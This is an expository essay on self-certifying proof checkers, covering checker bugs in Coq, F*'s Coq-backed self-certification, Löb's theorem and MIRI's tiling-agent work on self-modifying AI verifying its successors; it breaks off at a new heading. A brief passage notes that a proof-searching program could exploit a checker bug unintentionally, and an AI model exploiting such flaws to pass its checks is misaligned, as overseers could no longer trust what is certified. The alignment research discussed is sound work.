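# Self-certifying proof checkers and the limits of verifying one's own trusted base

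## Why a checker's approval of itself is weak evidence

Let C be a proof checker for a logic L. C is faithful to L if it accepts a formula only when that formula has a proof in L. Write Corr(C) for the formula that expresses this property. C's developers can write a proof of Corr(C) and have C check it. The circularity argument, set out next, is an objection to treating C's approval of that proof as strong evidence that C is faithful.

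1. C's acceptance of a formula guarantees that L proves the formula only if C is faithful.
2. Nobody yet knows whether C is faithful, since settling that was the point of the exercise.
3. A faithful checker, given a correct proof of its own faithfulness, accepts it.
4. Some unfaithful checkers also accept a purported proof of their own faithfulness, although the formula is false.
5. An observer who sees only the acceptance therefore cannot tell whether it came from a faithful checker or an unfaithful one.

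A checker's approval of itself is weak evidence because faulty checkers that approve themselves are easy to build. The extreme case is a program that ignores the proof and prints "accept" whatever the input. It accepts an empty file as proof that it is faithful, and also as proof that it is not. Edward Z. Yang makes the point in *The new Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a blog post on self-certifying software, with a trivial program that always claims to be correct.

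One could object that nobody would be taken in by this program, because a single test with a bad proof of 0 = 1 exposes it. A checker with one bad rule is harder to catch. Suppose that L is ordinary arithmetic and that C implements every rule correctly except generalisation, the rule that passes from a claim about x to the same claim about all numbers. The rule carries a side condition: x must not occur in any assumption still in force, since otherwise x does not stand for an arbitrary number. The programmer forgot to test for this. C then accepts the following derivation:

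- Assume x = 0.
- Generalise, illegally, to "every number is 0".
- Discharge the assumption, which gives "if x = 0, then every number is 0".
- No assumption remains in force, so put 0 for x: "if 0 = 0, then every number is 0".
- Since 0 = 0, every number is 0, and in particular 1 = 0.
- Arithmetic also proves that 1 is not 0, and from a contradiction ordinary logic derives any formula at all, Corr(C) included.

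This checker would reject nearly all the random nonsense a tester fed it. It behaves exactly as a correct checker would on every proof that respects the side condition.

Faults with this effect occur in widely used software. Coq (now called Rocq) is a proof assistant, a program in which people write formal proofs and have a small kernel check them. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) describes the rules behind Coq as well studied, with a recent exception in which a new axiom caused a problem with one of the checking algorithms, but it also reports that users keep finding accepted proofs of False, the formula that stands for a contradiction. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2024), Sozeau, Forster and colleagues report an average of one critical bug a year. They attribute these bugs to the code, because an efficient kernel relies on unstated invariants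 that later changes can easily break. While such a bug is present, anyone who can prove False can also use Coq to prove that Coq is correct.

Carneiro (2019), in *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch*, states the argument compactly. Suppose that one theorem prover, A, checks a correctness proof for another, B. In his words, "A must be trusted, even if A = B". The proof gives reason to trust B only if A is already trusted, and this is still so when A and B are the same program. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) adds that a self-verifier could contain an error that makes it wrongly certify its own correctness. The paper raises this objection to the frequent proposal that self-verification could end the regress in which each verifier needs another to verify it.

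### What a self-check can still add

Self-checking still has some value. Carneiro himself grants that a prover that has verified itself offers a much greater guarantee than one that has not. The way people come to write such a proof explains why the two remarks are consistent.

An honest author goes through the checker's code case by case. When she reaches generalisation, she has to prove that the code tests the side condition. It does not, so her proof stalls and she finds the bug. If L is sound (all its theorems are true), it has no proof of the formula she is trying to prove, because that formula is false. She could finish only by making, somewhere in her proof, the same error that C fails to detect. That could happen, but it would be an unlucky accident. Much of the evidence therefore comes from an honest person having completed the proof, and less from C's approval of it.

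As an invented example, suppose that before the project starts, an observer is 90% confident that C is faithful. She assigns 8% to an accidental bug that the self-proof would probably expose, and 2% to a bug that also corrupts the self-proof, so that C accepts the purported proof anyway. The project succeeds if the authors finish a proof and C accepts it. She puts the chance of success at 90% if C is faithful, because the project could still fail for other reasons, such as the proof growing too long.

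| State of the checker | Belief before | Chance of success | Belief after (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90% | 90% | 96.9% |
| Bug that the self-proof would probably expose | 8% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Bug that also corrupts the self-proof | 2% | 90% | 2.2% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Multiplying each belief by the chance of success gives 0.81, 0.008 and 0.018, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.836, gives the updated belief. The total probability of a bug falls substantially, from 10% to about 3.1%, entirely because the self-proof would probably have exposed an accidental bug. The odds of a faithful checker against one that corrupts its own proof remain 45 to 1. Even if the self-proof were certain to expose every accidental bug, about a 2.2% chance of a bug would remain. Running the same check again would not reduce it, since a deterministic program returns the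 same answer for the same input, barring hardware faults.

If the observer had placed her whole 10% of doubt on the corrupting bug, her confidence would have stayed at exactly 90%. If she had placed it on a program that accepts everything, her confidence should have fallen to about 89%, because such a program always passes its self-check, while a faithful checker passes only 90% of the time in this example.

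How we divide the doubt between the two kinds of bug depends on who supplies the proof. Liesnikov and Cockx (2024) note that critical bugs still turn up in proof assistants but are hard to exploit by accident. This supports the table's low figure of 10% for an honest, hand-written self-proof. It gives little reassurance when the recipient of a proof does not trust the sender, which is the situation that the paper *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* addresses. A hostile sender can look for the missing test and submit the short derivation of 1 = 0, followed by any conclusion they want. The same bug then belongs in the bottom row of the table. A program that searches for proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts could also exploit the bug without anyone intending it.

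The table also leaves out mistakes in Corr(C) itself. If the formula as written expresses less than faithfulness, a checker can correctly accept a valid proof of it and still be unfaithful. Carneiro therefore counts both the verifier's binary and the statement of the correctness theorem as trusted in his Metamath Zero project. The proof need not be trusted, assuming the binary checks it correctly. To address the circularity, he makes the self-certifying part small enough for a person to inspect easily.

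A self-check works as a very demanding test of the checker's code. Passing it can rule out faults that would have prevented a valid proof from succeeding, which greatly reduces doubt if most of the prior suspicion fell on those faults. But the checker remains in the trusted base, the set of things whose failure could let a false claim pass. Reducing doubt further requires outside evidence, from either inspection or an independent checker.

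### How Coq certified the first F* typechecker

The best-documented attempt to use self-checking without circular reasoning is that of F*, a programming language developed by researchers at Microsoft Research, INRIA and elsewhere. A type in F* can express a logical claim about a program, for instance that a function returns only elements of the list it received. The typechecker, which decides whether a program has its declared type, therefore functions largely as a proof checker. In *Self-certification*, Strub, Swamy and colleagues (2012) complained that languages like F* helped people verify other programs while their own implementations lacked machine-checked verification. They set out to write the F* typechecker in F* and verify it.

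The core F* typechecker is approximately 5,500 lines of F* code, according to Swamy, Chen and colleagues (2013) in *Secure Distributed Programming with Value-Dependent Types*. Its specification, also written in F*, was strong enough to ensure that the typechecker computes valid typing derivations. A typing derivation records every rule application that gives a program its type, so it serves as a formal proof. When run on its own source code, the core typechecker produced a typing derivation for itself.

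Up to this point, the F* researchers had only the typechecker's approval of itself, which was weak evidence for the reasons given above. They strengthened it by exporting the derivation to Coq, where they had separately formalised F*'s typing rules and proved theorems about them. Coq checked the derivation against those rules. The researchers then combined the checked derivation with the theorems to conclude, inside Coq, that the typechecker was correct.

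A typechecker that accepted everything would have failed at the export, because it would have had no valid derivation to export. One with a bad rule would have produced a derivation containing an illegal step, and Coq would have rejected that step unless Coq or the formalised rules had a fault that let it through. Running the typechecker on its own source code produced the certificate. This let the authors use F* features such as automated proof and unrestricted recursion, instead of writing the whole typechecker under Coq's stricter discipline. The certificate was credible because Coq had checked it. In Carneiro's terms, A was Coq and B was the F* typechecker.

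Coq therefore had to be trusted, and its record of about one critical bug a year applies here too. In an earlier version of their abstract, Strub and colleagues wrote that the implementations of F* and similar languages were less safe than Coq's. The theorems used in the last step were also not fully proved in Coq. Swamy and colleagues reported in 2013 that the Coq proof of the central result, that a program keeps its type as it runs, assumed a few standard lemmas. Their proof that the part of F* reserved for proofs is consistent was not yet in Coq. The certificate also covered only the core typechecker, not the full compiler, which was about 35,000 lines in a different language, F#.

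Once certified, the typechecker was "emancipated" from Coq, as Strub and colleagues put it. Any program it accepts has a valid typing derivation under the rules formalised in Coq, and nobody needs to run Coq again to establish this. They saw this partly as a matter of efficiency, since checking large certificates in Coq takes a lot of computation. It also meant the typechecker could be used in settings for which Coq was never intended, such as on a machine that has to certify code received over a network before running it.

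Emancipation also extends to later versions of the typechecker. A programmer who rewrites it, for example to make it faster, can give the new version the same specification and check it with the certified version. If the certified version accepts it, the new one also computes valid derivations, and Yang points out that no certificate needs to be exported to Coq. The old version's approval is useful evidence here because the grounds for trusting that version came from outside it.

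Yang's objection concerns a different sort of change, one made to the specification. His title alludes to Ken Thompson's attack through a compiler that compiles itself, but he thinks a typechecker is less exposed to that danger because it inserts nothing into the programs it checks. The theorems showing that the typing rules are sound were proved in Coq, and they do not exist in the emancipated F* world. If somebody adds a typing rule that allows false claims, then changes the typechecker and the specification to match, the old typechecker can correctly verify that the new one computes exactly the derivations the amended rules permit. It will therefore accept the new typechecker even though the new type system is unsound.

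Anyone who changes the rules must therefore go back to Coq and adjust the theorems there to justify trusting the new logic. Yang adds that they can then still use the old typechecker to certify the new one's code. If only the code changes, the old typechecker is enough.

Yang thought the specification was less likely to change for a language as expressive as F*, though he advised keeping the Coq code. But the language did change considerably. Swamy and colleagues reported in 2013 that, since first presenting F* in 2011, they had revised the system that separates proofs from ordinary programs and added effects such as exceptions. In _Dependent Types and Multi-Monadic Effects in F*_, Swamy, Hriţcu and colleagues (2016) presented a version that they called completely redesigned. A certificate for the 2012 rules does not by itself certify a type system with different rules.

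### Why this is not Gödel's theorem

The circularity argument is distinct from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which a consistent logic containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem concerns what a correct checker can prove, and it would hold even if no program had ever contained a bug. The circularity argument concerns what an observer may infer from an acceptance while the checker is in doubt. It applies to every checker, including one for a logic too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply, and to a human referee who vouches for her own competence.

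Either limit can be present without the other. If an infallible authority guaranteed that C was faithful, the circularity would disappear, but C would still never accept a proof of L's consistency, provided that L is consistent and strong enough for the theorem to apply. If L were instead one of the unusual logics that prove their own consistency, C might accept that proof, but an observer would still have to ask whether C had accepted it only because a side condition was missing.

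Yampolskiy lists Gödel's theorem and the possibility of a self-concealing error as constraints on self-verifiers, but he then groups the regress of verifiers and several other obstacles under "unverifiability", which he calls a more general result than incompleteness. The shared name obscures a difference that matters in practice. Under Gödel's theorem, L can't prove that all its own theorems are true, since that would yield a proof of its consistency, but it can still prove that a particular program follows L's rules. The F* typechecker derived such a claim about itself before Coq checked the derivation, and the only question was whether anyone had reason to believe it.

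## What Gödel's and Löb's theorems forbid a checker to prove

A natural rule for updating a proof checker would be to replace it once it has accepted a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. Löb's theorem, which generalises Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, rules this out when both checkers use the same logic, even if the new checker is an exact copy of the old one.

### The assumptions

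Let T be a theory, meaning a logic and its axioms. Both theorems assume that a program can list T's axioms and that T contains enough arithmetic to reason about finite strings of symbols. Gödel's theorem also assumes that T is consistent. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has the usual rules for addition and multiplication, plus induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

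Every string of symbols has a numerical code, so proofs in T can be described in T's own language. "p codes a T-proof of φ" becomes a formula about numbers, and a program can decide whether it holds by checking the coded proof line by line. The provability predicate □φ is the formula "some number codes a T-proof of φ". Con(T), the usual formula for T's consistency, is ¬□(0 = 1).

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb formulated them by modifying the more complicated conditions that Hilbert and Bernays introduced in 1939.

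- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ can be checked by computation, and T can reproduce that computation. D2 holds because adding one line to a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ, and T can verify this. D3 is D1 stated inside T, which means T proves that if φ is provable, then so is the statement that φ is provable.

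Proving D3 takes the most work. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (Paulson, 2021) gives the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem, for a theory of finite sets equivalent in strength to PA. The proof relies on a lemma that the theory proves α → □α for every Σ sentence α. A Σ sentence claims, in essence, that some finite object passes a mechanical check. D3 follows because □φ is itself a Σ sentence. Paulson proves the lemma by induction on the structure of α, and he found that lengthy deductions inside the theory seemed unavoidable.

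Grobner (2026) notes in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* that the derivability conditions hold for any T that includes arithmetic with induction for Σ formulas. The conditions, especially D3, can fail in weaker theories, and some self-verifying logics rely on this.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

The formula □φ → φ is the reflection principle for φ: if φ is provable, then φ. All of PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers, so one might expect PA to prove this formula for every φ. Löb showed that it does so only where it already proves φ. In general:

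**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to its own provability, which Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies. For any formula with one free variable, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to that formula applied to the sentence's own code. For the formula "if x is provable, then φ", the lemma gives a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

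Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. □φ → φ. This is the supposition.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence that defines ψ.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Line 2 is a theorem of T, so by D1 T proves that it is provable.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). By D2, if ψ has a proof, then so does "if ψ is provable, then φ".
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). By D2 again, if ψ has a proof and "ψ is provable" has one too, then φ has a proof.
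6. □ψ → □□ψ. By D3, if ψ has a proof, then "ψ is provable" does have one.
7. □ψ → □φ. Lines 5 and 6 combine: if ψ is provable, then φ is provable.
8. □ψ → φ. Line 1 allows the step from "φ is provable" to φ itself.
9. ψ. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines ψ.
10. □ψ. T has now proved ψ, so by D1 it proves that ψ is provable.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

T proves Löb's theorem in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ, but it does not prove the stronger formula (□φ → φ) → φ for every φ. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the confusion between the two into a puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. If φ has no proof, then □φ is false, so □φ → φ holds automatically and the stronger formula gives φ. It would follow that "all statements which lack proofs are true", including 2 = 1. The derivation of the stronger formula fails at line 10, because D1 applies only to theorems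 of T. If □φ → φ is only a temporary assumption, then ψ is a consequence of that assumption and not a theorem.

### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

When φ is 0 = 1, the reflection principle becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), Löb's theorem would give a T-proof of 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second theorem.

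Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which may make it less mysterious. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ has no T-proof. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because φ has no T-proof exactly when ¬φ can be added to T without contradiction. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

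### What this means for the update rule

Let C be a checker for T, and write Acc(φ) for the formula "C accepts some purported proof of φ". The update rule requires a T-proof of Acc(φ) → φ for every φ.

T can prove that some faithful checkers never accept a falsehood, such as one that rejects every input. But a useful checker also has to accept every correct proof. Suppose T proves that C does, so that T proves □φ → Acc(φ). If T also proves Acc(φ) → φ, then it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Since φ could be any formula, T proves every formula, including 0 = 1.

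The argument did not use the assumption that C is faithful. If C is faithful and T is sound, every instance of Acc(φ) → φ is true, so T fails to prove something true about a checker that works perfectly. Rewriting the checker in another language or with a cleverer algorithm does not help if T can still prove that the new checker accepts all of T's proofs. Replacing □ with another provability predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions does not help either, because Löb's theorem applies to every such predicate (Arbital, *Löb's theorem*). *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* (Grigoryan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI agent trying to prove that whatever its successor recommends is safe.

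#### Why the claim is a schema

T can express "whatever C accepts is true" only as a schema, with a separate formula Acc(φ) → φ for each sentence φ. To write it as one sentence, T would need a formula True(x) for which it proved True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. By the diagonal lemma, T would also prove λ ↔ ¬True(λ) for some sentence λ, which contradicts True(λ) ↔ λ. A consistent T therefore cannot define truth for its own language, a result known as Tarski's theorem.

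A stronger logic can define truth for the formulas of a weaker theory. Paulson's proof uses a short recursive definition to evaluate each formula of his finite-set theory as true or false. That definition is written in the higher-order logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, not in the finite-set theory.

#### Why restricting it to safety claims does not help

T can also define truth for its own formulas up to any fixed complexity, measured by how many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate. If we require C to be right only about simple safety claims, T can therefore express that requirement as a single sentence, but T still cannot prove it.

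For example, let Safe(a) be the formula "program a never writes outside its own directory". If T proved Acc(Safe(a)) → Safe(a) for every program a, then by Löb's theorem T would prove Safe(a) for every program, including one whose first instruction overwrites a system file. But T can also prove that this program is not safe, by simulating its first step, so T would be inconsistent.

One false instance is enough, and the same reasoning covers any claim that something bad never happens, if a computation can recognise a violation. Claims whose failure never shows up in a finite computation are slightly different, because T may be unable to prove that a program runs forever even when it does. Reflection for the family of claims "program a eventually halts" would force T to prove that every program halts. T would then be inconsistent, because it can also prove that an obvious infinite loop never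 halts. If the family covered only programs that loop forever without T being able to prove it, T would prove falsehoods but might remain consistent.

Finally, suppose every claim in the restricted family is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove reflection for these claims only if it can already prove each of them directly, in which case C's approval isn't needed to establish any of them.

### What T can still prove

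Despite these limits, anyone can still use a proof they have. For any particular number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it does not, T can verify this by computation, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) calls this explicit reflection and traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938. Löb's theorem instead concerns □φ, which states only that some proof of φ exists. An old checker can therefore accept any specific result that comes with its proof, but T cannot guarantee in advance all the results that a new checker might accept later.

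T can also prove that C is faithful, meaning that whatever C accepts has a proof in T (Acc(φ) → □φ). The conclusion is about provability rather than truth, so neither Löb's theorem nor Tarski's is an obstacle, and T can express the claim as one sentence covering all formulas. The F* typechecker's claim about its own derivations was of this sort. Inferring φ from □φ would require reflection.

One can also prove T's consistency in a stronger theory. Set theory proves that PA is consistent, because it can treat the natural numbers as a set and define truth for arithmetic over it. A much smaller extension, T + Con(T), adds Con(T) as an axiom and so proves T's consistency in one line. Pudlák's *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that T + Con(T) also proves reflection for T's theorems of the form "every number n has property P", where a computation can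 decide whether a given n has P. If such a theorem were false, some n would lack P, and T could verify this by computation. T would then prove both the theorem and its negation, contrary to Con(T).

Many safety claims are claims that a program will never do a certain thing, and a person who trusts T + Con(T) can trust every claim of this form that T proves. But Con(T) is then part of the trusted base, and T + Con(T) does not prove its own consistency. Someone who doubts that T is consistent gains nothing from a proof that takes Con(T) as an axiom. A proof of consistency in set theory relies on much stronger assumptions than PA's, and it will convince only people who already trust those assumptions.

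### Consistency up to a fixed length

If T is consistent, then for each particular n it can also prove Con(T, n), the statement that no T-proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. It can do this by going through every string of at most n symbols, since there are finitely many. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and a realistic proof is far longer.

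Much shorter proofs exist. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether T can prove Con(T, n) with a proof whose length in symbols grows only polynomially with n. Pudlák (2016) reports in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that it can, citing his own earlier result. The method uses the partial definitions of truth mentioned above. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, so one partial definition covers them all. T proves that the axioms of this size are true under that definition and that the rules preserve truth. It follows in T that 0 = 1 cannot appear in such a proof.

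But Friedman showed that the proofs need at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. Pudlák later raised this bound to roughly n/(log n)², for proof systems that allow a proof to introduce a name for an object it has shown to exist. For n equal to one billion, that is about a million symbols, ignoring the constant factor. The statement itself is much shorter, since a billion takes only 30 binary digits to write.

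*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains why the lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved that Con(T, n) holds for all n, substituting a particular number into that proof would give a proof of Con(T, n) whose length grew only with the number of digits in n. For large n, this proof would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows.

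For a checker that refuses any input above N symbols, the same approach proves more than consistency. T proves every instance of "if φ has a proof with at most N symbols, then φ". Either such a proof exists, in which case T proves φ, or T can verify by exhaustive search that no such proof exists. Löb's theorem does not apply because D1 fails for provability within N symbols, since a theorem of T might have no proof that short.

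Proof length becomes a more serious problem when the assurance about a theory must be proved in a weaker one. This would happen if an update moved from T to T + Con(T) and the old checker had to approve a proof that the new logic has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of such statements. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that the question is open and that confirming the conjecture would show that P ≠ NP. They also show that PA does have polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of one natural stronger theory, PA plus "slow consistency", an axiom that PA cannot prove but that is weaker than Con(PA).

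In *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), Timothy Chow considers what bounded results would be worth to a sceptic who does not trust PA but accepts some weaker system. She might decide that looking for a contradiction in PA was pointless if she saw a proof in the weaker system that PA has none shorter than n, where n is close to the greatest length anyone could write down. But if conjectures like Pudlák's are right, any proof short enough for her to read would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

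### Artemov's series of instances

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem is mistaken and that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's mathematics but objects to using the formula Con(PA) to express PA's consistency.

PA's axioms describe the natural numbers, but they also hold in nonstandard models, which contain additional elements larger than every natural number. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), there is a model in which Con(PA) is false. In that model, some additional element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", but it does not code any finite derivation that a person or program could write. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency, which concerns only actual derivations. He proposes to express consistency as a series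 of sentences: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

If PA is consistent, it proves each sentence in the series by a simple computation. To prove the series as a whole, *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) defines a selector proof as a pair: a program s that takes a number n and returns a PA-proof of the n-th sentence, and a single PA-proof that s succeeds for every n.

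For the consistency of PA, the program takes a derivation D, computes a bound on the complexity of its formulas, and selects a partial definition of truth that covers them. It then constructs a proof that every line of D is true under this definition and that 0 = 1 is not, so 0 = 1 does not occur in D. The definition of truth can change from one derivation to the next, so Tarski's theorem is not an obstacle. Grobner extends the result to ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and to many other theories.

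The dispute is over what this proves. On the ordinary reading, Con(PA) is about the natural numbers and means exactly that no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. Nonstandard models explain why PA does not prove that sentence, but they do not change its meaning. With Artemov's method, PA proves that, for every x, the sentence "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. To conclude that no x codes such a proof, PA would again need a reflection principle, which would let it pass from "provable" to "true" for all these sentences at once.

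For a particular derivation the step is harmless, because the program supplies an explicit proof. But anyone who has the derivation can read its last line to see whether it is 0 = 1. New assurance would have to come from the general claim, which covers derivations nobody has yet seen. Grobner agrees that selector proofs give neither Con(T) nor a general inference from provability to truth. The update rule needs that inference, so selector proofs do not rescue it.

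Heck's *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) raises a further problem. For any theory that contains a minimal amount of arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA proves that, for every x, the theory proves that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. This holds even for inconsistent theories, such as PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If x codes a proof of 0 = 1, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the sentence that x codes no such proof. If x does not code one, the theory proves this by computation.

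Artemov discusses a selector built on the same trick and denies that it is a genuine consistency proof. He requires a selector proof to formalise a sound informal argument, and only people can judge whether it does. He defends this reliance on judgement by arguing that the traditional view needs it too, since somebody has to decide that Con(PA), not some contrived substitute, expresses consistency. This is a fair point about the philosophy of mathematics, but it does not help someone relying on a checker, because the genuine and fake selectors both come with a valid PA-proof that they succeed, and a checker would correctly accept both.

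The informal requirement is also weaker than it may seem. Grobner's theorem covers every extension of PA, consistent or not, that is in the language of arithmetic and has axioms a program can list. It therefore applies to PA plus 0 = 1, where the selector uses the false axiom to prove that the axiom is true. Artemov maintains that the informal proof fails if the theory is inconsistent. He is right if an informal proof must start from true premises, but then the assurance comes from already believing the axioms. He acknowledges in the 2024 paper that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts T.

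Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently showed that, even on Artemov's terms, PA cannot prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA), because PA has no selector proof of it. A checker whose logic is PA therefore could not use Artemov's method to approve a replacement that added Con(PA) to its axioms.

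## How much logic a successor may use

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff studied the update rule that Löb's theorem excludes, in a setting where the old program builds its own replacement. They called their programs tiling agents because each agent approves a close copy of itself, which approves another, in a repeating pattern. One question in this model is whether the successor's logic must be weaker than the logic that approved it, or may be equally strong or stronger.

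In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky announced a draft and explained why the agents rely on proofs. If each modification carries an independent chance of disaster, the risk accumulates. With a 1% chance each time, an agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 modifications and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 1,000. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step. Yudkowsky conceded that the model was very far from a realistic AI, but thought anyone who could not solve the simple version must also be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

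### The Löbian obstacle

A tiling agent has a theory T, a goal and a set of possible actions. For an action b, Goal(b) is the statement "if the agent performs b, then it achieves the goal or nothing important changes". The agent performs b only after finding a T-proof of Goal(b). Building a successor is an action, so it also requires such a proof.

The parent may not rely on predicting each of the successor's moves, because a successor it could predict that way would hardly be more capable than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about all the successor's actions at once. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a later paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this kind of reasoning, which they call Vingean reflection.

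Suppose that the successor uses the same theory T and the same rule for acting.

1. By reading the successor's code, the parent proves that if the successor performs b, then □Goal(b).
2. The parent needs to prove that if the successor performs b, then Goal(b).
3. The direct way from line 1 to line 2 is the reflection principle □Goal(b) → Goal(b), for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions for which it already proves Goal(b).

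The Löbian obstacle is that the parent cannot conclude that its successor's actions will meet the goal, even though it knows that the successor will act only on proofs in a theory the parent uses.

The obstacle blocks the general argument, but a parent may still be able to approve particular successors. If a successor has only three possible actions, the parent can try to prove Goal(b) for each one separately. *a simple model of the loebstacle* examines an infinite series of agents that all use PA and can each continue, quit or explode. Each agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first action it can prove will yield at least the payoff it is considering. In some versions of this search self-trust fails, and the post concludes that such agents need "Löbian shortcuts" to trust the agents that follow.

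### Descending trust

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. To approve a successor that uses a theory S, the parent needs uniform reflection for S. Uniform reflection consists of the axiom "for every number n, if S proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for each formula φ(x). Let PA₀ be PA, let PA₁ be PA₀ plus uniform reflection for PA₀, and let PA₂ be PA₁ plus uniform reflection for PA₁. A parent that uses PA₂ can then approve a successor that uses PA₁, which can in turn approve a successor that uses PA₀.

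- The first agent uses PA₂ and builds a successor that acts only on PA₁-proofs. Since PA₂ includes reflection for PA₁, the first agent can prove that whatever the successor does will meet the goal. This covers the building of the third agent, because the successor must justify that action too.
- The second agent uses PA₁ and approves a successor that uses PA₀, by the same argument.
- The third agent uses PA₀, which is plain PA, and cannot give this argument for another agent that uses PA. PA does prove reflection for any fixed finite set of its own axioms, so the third agent could approve a successor restricted to such a set, but that successor would be weaker still.

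Starting with a stronger theory delays the end of the sequence but does not prevent it. If the first agent uses a theory that contains PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, its successor must still use one particular PAₙ, and each later successor must use a lower-numbered theory until one reaches PA₀. Infinite ordinals, which continue the numbering beyond the finite numbers, do not help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

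Each generation also loses the ability to prove some useful things. A Goodstein sequence starts from any number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step replaces every 2 by 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 by 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes an astronomical number of steps to reach 0.

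For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. PA₁ can therefore use uniform reflection to conclude that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which PA cannot prove. If a plan depends on whether a program that computes these sequences always finishes, the second agent might approve the plan, but the third could not.

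### Chains that never reach the bottom

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite descending chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory extends PA and contains reflection for the next. No theory in the chain contains reflection for itself.

The simple version of this chain is inconsistent. All the theories are defined the same way apart from their index, so T₀ can prove that raising every index in a T₀-proof by one gives a T₁-proof. If φ mentions no index, T₀ can then pass from "T₀ proves φ" to "T₁ proves φ", and from there to φ. T₀ therefore proves its own reflection principle for every such φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves every such φ, including 0 = 1.

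They repaired the chain by making Tₙ's reflection axiom for Tₙ₊₁ conditional on n not coding a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF. If ZF is consistent, PA can verify this condition for each particular n by computation, so every theory in the chain can use its reflection axioms. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would prove ZF consistent. T₀ therefore cannot show that raising the indices always works, and the argument for inconsistency fails.

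An argument from outside the chain shows that the repaired chain is consistent. Suppose that T₀ proved a contradiction. Some axiom in the proof would be false, and it could only be a reflection axiom whose condition held, so T₁ would also prove something false. The same reasoning would apply to T₁, then to T₂, and so on, so the condition would hold for every n and ZF would be consistent. A modest extension of PA can carry out this argument. If T₀ did prove a contradiction, that extension would therefore prove the consistency of ZF, which it is too weak to do.

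But with this repair, T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. Assuming in T₀ that the condition holds for every n leads to a contradiction by the earlier argument, so T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF contains a contradiction. This conclusion is false if ZF is consistent. T₀ is consistent but not Σ1-sound, meaning that it can prove that a finite object with a checkable property exists when none does. An agent that used T₀ could prove that a search for a contradiction in ZF will eventually stop, and it might schedule an important task for after the search.

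### Parametric polymorphism

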